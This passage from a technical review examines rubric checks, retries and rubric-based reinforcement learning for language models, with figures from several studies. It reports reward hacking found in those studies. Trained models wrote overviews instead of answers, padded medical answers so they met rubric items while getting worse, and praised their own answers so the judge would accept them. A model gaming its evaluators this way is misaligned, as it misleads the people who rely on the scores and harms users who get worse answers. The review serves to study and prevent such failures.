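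The first row makes the difference look larger than it is for any one lawyer. Each comparison between two levels of a task had about 17 votes. If each vote is right 66.9% of the time and the votes are independent, the majority is right about 93% of the time. Pooling rubric scores helps less because it only gives a better estimate of what the rubric measures, which may not be the intended quality.

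Length explains much of the advantage. The better answer was longer in 99.3% of comparisons. Yang and colleagues had some of the lawyers repeat 300 comparisons after regenerating the weaker answer to make it longer than the excellent one. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If being longer helps the excellent answer as much as being shorter hurts it, its win rate with length balanced is the average of the two, 57.0%. That isn't far above the rubric's 54.2%, though the two figures come from different samples, and nobody repeated the rubric scoring with the longer answers. The extra length may also have improved the weaker answers by adding useful analysis.

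Lawyers with at least 20 years of experience chose the intended answer in 55.7% of comparisons, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. The more experienced lawyers may have been less impressed by length, or the "excellent" answers may not have been much better.

The rubrics also had weaknesses. In about three quarters of the single-criterion comparisons, answers from two different levels got the same number of points. Yang and colleagues examined the purpose of 84 items and found that 80% related to the six qualities, mostly to completeness. A rubric that mainly checks whether an answer covers certain points is poor at separating two answers that cover them all, and one with more items on depth or judgement might do better. The experiment can't show whether the criteria were poor or whether the answers differed in a kind of quality that no list would capture.

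Penalties caused a further problem when GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics. Better answers earned more points but also lost more, an average of 3.0 for excellent answers and 1.9 for intermediate ones. GPT-5.4 ranked excellent answers above intermediate ones on 37% of tasks with penalties included and on 83% without them. A longer answer has more room for mistakes, so penalties can favour an answer that attempts less. Removing penalties made little difference to the human scores, which suggests that GPT-5.4 applied them too readily.

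All eight model judges also recovered the intended order better by comparing answers than by scoring them. Claude Opus 4.8 was right on 89.0% of comparisons and 46.5% of rubric judgements. Length was so closely correlated with quality here that a judge that always picked the longer answer would have been right even more often.

Comparing outputs can't replace assertions, because the pipeline has to accept or reject each live output on its own. Comparison is more useful when a developer changes the prompt. Two financial summaries might both keep to five highlights, use a neutral tone and include only information from the table, while only one picks out what an investor needs to know. A reader who sees them side by side, at similar lengths, may be able to choose the better one even if they couldn't write a criterion that distinguishes them.

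## What happens when outputs are retried or models trained on the checks

When a check only reports failures, a wrong verdict does limited harm because someone can read the output and overrule it. But developers also use checks to retry until an output passes and show users that one, or to compute a reward for training the model. Both uses favour outputs that pass, including bad ones whose faults the checks miss.

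### Retrying until an output passes

Suppose 10% of a pipeline's outputs are bad, and its checks have a coverage of 60% and a false failure rate of 20%. The results for 1,000 first attempts would be:

| | Outputs | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 900 | 180 | 720 |
| Bad | 100 | 60 | 40 |

Of the 760 outputs that pass, 40 are bad, or 5.3%. If every new attempt has the same odds, retrying until one passes also leaves 5.3% bad, and takes 1/0.76 = 1.3 attempts on average. With a share b of bad outputs, coverage c and false failure rate f, the share that is still bad is

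b(1 − c) / [b(1 − c) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

Retrying lowers the share of bad outputs only if c is greater than f. If the checks flag good outputs more often than bad ones, retrying makes the results worse. EvalGen's checks for product descriptions, which catch 73% of bad descriptions and wrongly fail 39% of good ones, would reduce the share of bad descriptions from 49% to 30%, with an average of 2.3 attempts per accepted description.

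Retrying can't remove a fault that no check covers. Suppose the 40 bad outputs that passed are all financial summaries that report a fall in revenue as a rise, and no check tests for this. They made up 4% of first attempts but 5.3% of what users see, because the checks discarded only other outputs. Allowing more retries doesn't change this share, since such a summary passes the first time.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for a limited number of attempts. Let a be the chance that an attempt is good and passes, and s the chance that it passes at all. The chance of delivering a good output within N attempts is

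(a / s) × [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ]

Here a is 0.72 and s is 0.76, so the chance is 72% with one attempt, 89% with two and 93% with three. It can never exceed a/s, which is 94.7%.

### Hard inputs

These figures assume that all inputs are equally difficult. Suppose instead that the model always fails on 5% of inputs, such as empty tables, and that these account for half of the bad outputs. Each bad output still has a 40% chance of passing. With a single attempt, the checks flag three out of five of these inputs. If the pipeline retries until something passes, all of them eventually produce a bad output that passes. The overall share of bad outputs is then 7.6% instead of 5.3%, and the developer no longer sees failures that would have appeared in a report.

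With a limit of three attempts, about one in five of the hopeless inputs would still be flagged. The outcome also depends on how much the verdicts vary, because retrying can't get a mistake past a check that catches it every time.

Difficulty varies this much in practice. Iyengar reports that Llama 3 8B solves an average problem from MATH, a set of competition problems, 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

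Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect on programming problems. They accepted any solution that passed a benchmark's original tests, then used a much larger set of hidden tests to find which accepted solutions were wrong. Weaker models produced more of these false passes. Even with unlimited attempts, some models couldn't match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o.

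Stroebl and colleagues also calculated the best number of attempts when a wrong solution does harm. It was often five or fewer, even though they treated computation as free. When the harm from a wrong solution outweighed the benefit of a right one, the best number for a weak model could be zero. People wrote the tests in this study, and Stroebl and colleagues leave open whether tests written by a model would give the same results.

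They point out that they would have missed these errors if they had used the same tests to accept solutions and to evaluate them. A developer who retries outputs that fail the checks has the same problem, because every delivered output has passed and the dashboard shows no failures. It helps to record the results of first attempts and to label a random sample of delivered outputs.

### DSPy Assertions

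*DSPy Assertions* (2023), an early test of retrying on failed checks, extends DSPy, a framework for programming LLM pipelines. The developer attaches a condition and an error message to a step. If the output fails the condition, DSPy runs the step again with the failed output and the message added to the prompt. If the output still fails after the last retry, an "Assert" stops the pipeline, while a "Suggest" records the failure and lets the pipeline continue.

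The paper tests this on four tasks with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using conditions that people wrote. Outputs met the conditions up to 164% more often, and the number of high-quality responses rose by up to 37%. In writing answer choices for quiz questions, the share of valid results rose from 30.5% to 70.5%. Overall quality hardly changed in writing tweets that answer questions, so meeting more conditions doesn't always make an output better.

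It is hard to tell how much the error messages contributed to the quiz result. If each attempt had an independent 30.5% chance of being valid and a perfect check picked out the valid ones, three attempts without error messages would reach 66%. Real attempts at the same question aren't independent, so plain retries would probably do worse.

DSPy has since deprecated Assertions and directs users to a module called Refine. According to DSPy's *Output Refinement* guide, Refine and a simpler module, BestOfN, make up to N attempts and stop early if an output's score reaches a threshold. Refine also gives the model feedback between attempts. If no attempt reaches the threshold, BestOfN returns the one with the highest score, so a developer who wants to block bad outputs has to check the result again.

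### Training on generated checklists

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model on checklists that another model had written. They took 130,000 instructions from real conversations and had small models write answers of varying quality. Qwen2.5-72B then listed the ways an answer could fail as weighted yes-or-no questions.

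Next, the model being trained, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two responses to each instruction. The 72B model scored each response on each item 25 times, and the researchers averaged the scores. If code could check an item exactly, they averaged in the code's result too. They kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item, and trained the 7B model to prefer the response with the higher weighted score.

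| Benchmark | Before training | Same judge, no checklist | Checklists |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.3 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench, all constraints met | 71.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 28.8 | 36.2 |

The first three benchmarks measure how well a model follows instructions, and the last two measure how often its answers win comparisons on general requests. The 72B judge without a checklist lowered all five scores, so a larger teacher model alone can't explain the gains. Skywork, a specialised reward model, raised the AlpacaEval score much further, to 44.8, but lowered the FollowBench score to 69.5.

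The FollowBench score was also higher when the checklists were written after seeing sample answers (75.3) than when they were written from the instruction alone (72.8). The small gain on IFEval could be due to chance, since scores on that benchmark varied between training runs.

In early experiments by Viswanathan and colleagues, the model sometimes learned to write an overview of a response instead of the response itself. To prevent this, they added an item with the maximum weight to every checklist, requiring the response to address the request directly, without unnecessary information, and in a suitable tone.

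### Meeting the criteria without the quality

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguished two ways training can go wrong. The judge may credit an answer for criteria it doesn't meet, or the criteria may omit something that matters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on generated rubrics for medical and science questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models then graded the same answers.

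The study measured the judge's mistakes by taking the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met since the previous checkpoint and calculating the share that the whole panel rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. A judge's error rate on ordinary outputs is therefore a poor predictor of its error rate in training, because the model learns to produce answers that the judge wrongly credits.

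A stronger judge didn't solve the other problem. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the medical answers of the model trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness had improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

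Mahmoud and colleagues suggest an explanation. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight in the rubrics, while those about correctness or things to avoid carried only 8.6%. It is much easier to list the facts an answer should mention than all the ways it can be wrong, rambling or misleading. The evidence is correlational, and they trained only one model in each condition.

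*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up points, which lets an answer that misses the one urgent recommendation make up for it with several easy items. The paper reports training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and scoring it both on HealthBench's question-specific criteria, which resemble the training rubrics, and on criteria that physicians had agreed on, which weren't used in training.

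| Reward used in training | Question-specific criteria | Physicians' agreed criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must all pass | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |

In response to "My baby has a fever", the model trained on the weighted sum wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the referral to a doctor not be buried in text. Anyone who looked only at the first column would conclude that the training had worked.

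The incentive to name relevant items without discussing them existed before training. Adding such a mention to an answer raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

Changing how the criteria were combined recovered about a third of the loss, so adding up points can't fully explain it. The missing prohibitions that Mahmoud and colleagues describe may account for some of the rest. In the same paper, scores on held-out criteria fell in medicine, science and dialogue but rose in creative and other writing. An LLM judge gave all of these scores, though one from another company ranked the methods almost identically.

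Assertions avoid the problem that points have, because an output has to pass every assertion. But a single pass-or-fail verdict gives a model little to learn from. When the researchers merged all the criteria into one, about two thirds of the groups of answers sampled in training received identical rewards.

### Rewriting the criteria during training

Identical rewards are a problem because this kind of training compares several answers to the same request. If answer j gets reward Rⱼ, the model learns from its advantage,

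Aⱼ = (Rⱼ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

A model can't learn from rewards that are the same for every answer. A fixed list of criteria produces such rewards once the model usually passes every item, even if some answers are still much better than others. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that the most important property of a reward in this training is its ability to distinguish among very good answers.

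Fixed lists also can't cover tricks that the model discovers during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* cites a case in which a model learned to praise its own answers with phrases such as "the following advice is the most relevant", and the judge often accepted the claim.

The paper's method, OnlineRubrics, therefore adds criteria at every training step. It pairs eight answers from the current model with eight from an earlier version. OpenAI's o3-mini lists the differences in each pair that the existing criteria miss and turns them into weighted criteria. It then merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way, starting from human-written criteria.

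| Criteria used in training | Human rubrics, new requests | AlpacaEval wins | AlpacaEval wins, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Generated, fixed | 58.8 | 39.5 | 28.2 | 51.5 |
| Human, fixed | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Human, plus new ones from single answers | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| Human, plus new ones from pairs | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

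New criteria from pairs gave the best result in every column. On AlpacaEval, training on fixed human criteria raised the share of wins from 30.0% to 46.4%, but there was no gain after adjusting for length, which suggests that the model mostly learned to write longer answers. With new criteria from pairs, the gain after the adjustment was about two points. Since the starting criteria came from people, the experiment doesn't show how well the method would repair a generated list.

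Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, used a similar approach to train an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes long reports. GPT-4.1 wrote the initial criteria after reading search results. During training, it compared several reports on the same question and added criteria that rewarded their strengths and penalized faults, such as copying sources word for word to improve the citation score. The system removed any added criterion on which all the reports scored the same, and kept those whose scores varied most. Without the added criteria, average performance on three benchmarks was up to two points lower.

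Removing criteria that every output passes makes sense in training, but in a set of assertions it would discard checks for rare failures, such as the one for investment advice.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of the criteria at each training step, so the model can't tailor its answers to a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts.

### Whether the generator shares the model's blind spots

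A developer may use the same model, or a closely related one, to produce outputs and to write the criteria for them. If that model tends to overlook exchange rates, for example, it may misreport them in its summaries and also fail to write a criterion about them. With no criterion to catch these errors, retrying wouldn't remove them and training wouldn't discourage them.

Models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Having the same developer raised this rate by 6.6 percentage points on one set of questions and by about two on another. More accurate models also shared more errors, so choosing two strong models from different companies doesn't guarantee that their mistakes are independent.

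Evidence is mixed on whether models from the same family share more errors than unrelated models. *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of 17 models that answer questions about images, found an error correlation of 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested rough numerical estimates, found no clear difference between models from the same family and others. Both found substantial correlation even between unrelated models.

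Different judges also make some of the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight LLM judges. Taking a majority vote over more judge calls can increase the share of accepted answers that are wrong, if it raises the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a larger factor than the rate for right ones. This happened on the mathematics problems but not on a set of graduate-level science questions.

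None of these studies tested models that write criteria, and writing a criterion is a different task from meeting it. A model can write "every figure must match the table" and still misread the table. Shared blind spots seem more likely when a criterion requires specific knowledge. A model that doesn't know about a drug interaction can't write a criterion that names it, though it could write a general one that requires checking for interactions.

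In the experiment that provides the closest evidence, Shao and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 and its smaller judge with Qwen3-8B, the model they had built DR Tulu from, so that it both wrote and applied the criteria. After 1,000 training steps, the average score had risen from 53.9 to 58.3, compared with 59.6 with the GPT models. A model can therefore improve considerably when its own starting version writes the criteria. But average scores don't show which failures remained, and Qwen3-8B saw several reports at once when it wrote the criteria, which may have helped it notice faults it wouldn't have thought of from the question alone.

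The claim that a model's criteria miss its own typical failures is therefore only an inference. To test it, researchers could have two models write criteria for the same templates and produce outputs from them, then have people label the outputs and a single judge apply both lists of criteria. If the inference is right, each model's criteria would catch a smaller share of that model's bad outputs than the other model's criteria would. A developer with labelled outputs from one pipeline could run half of this test by comparing how many of the bad outputs each model's list catches.
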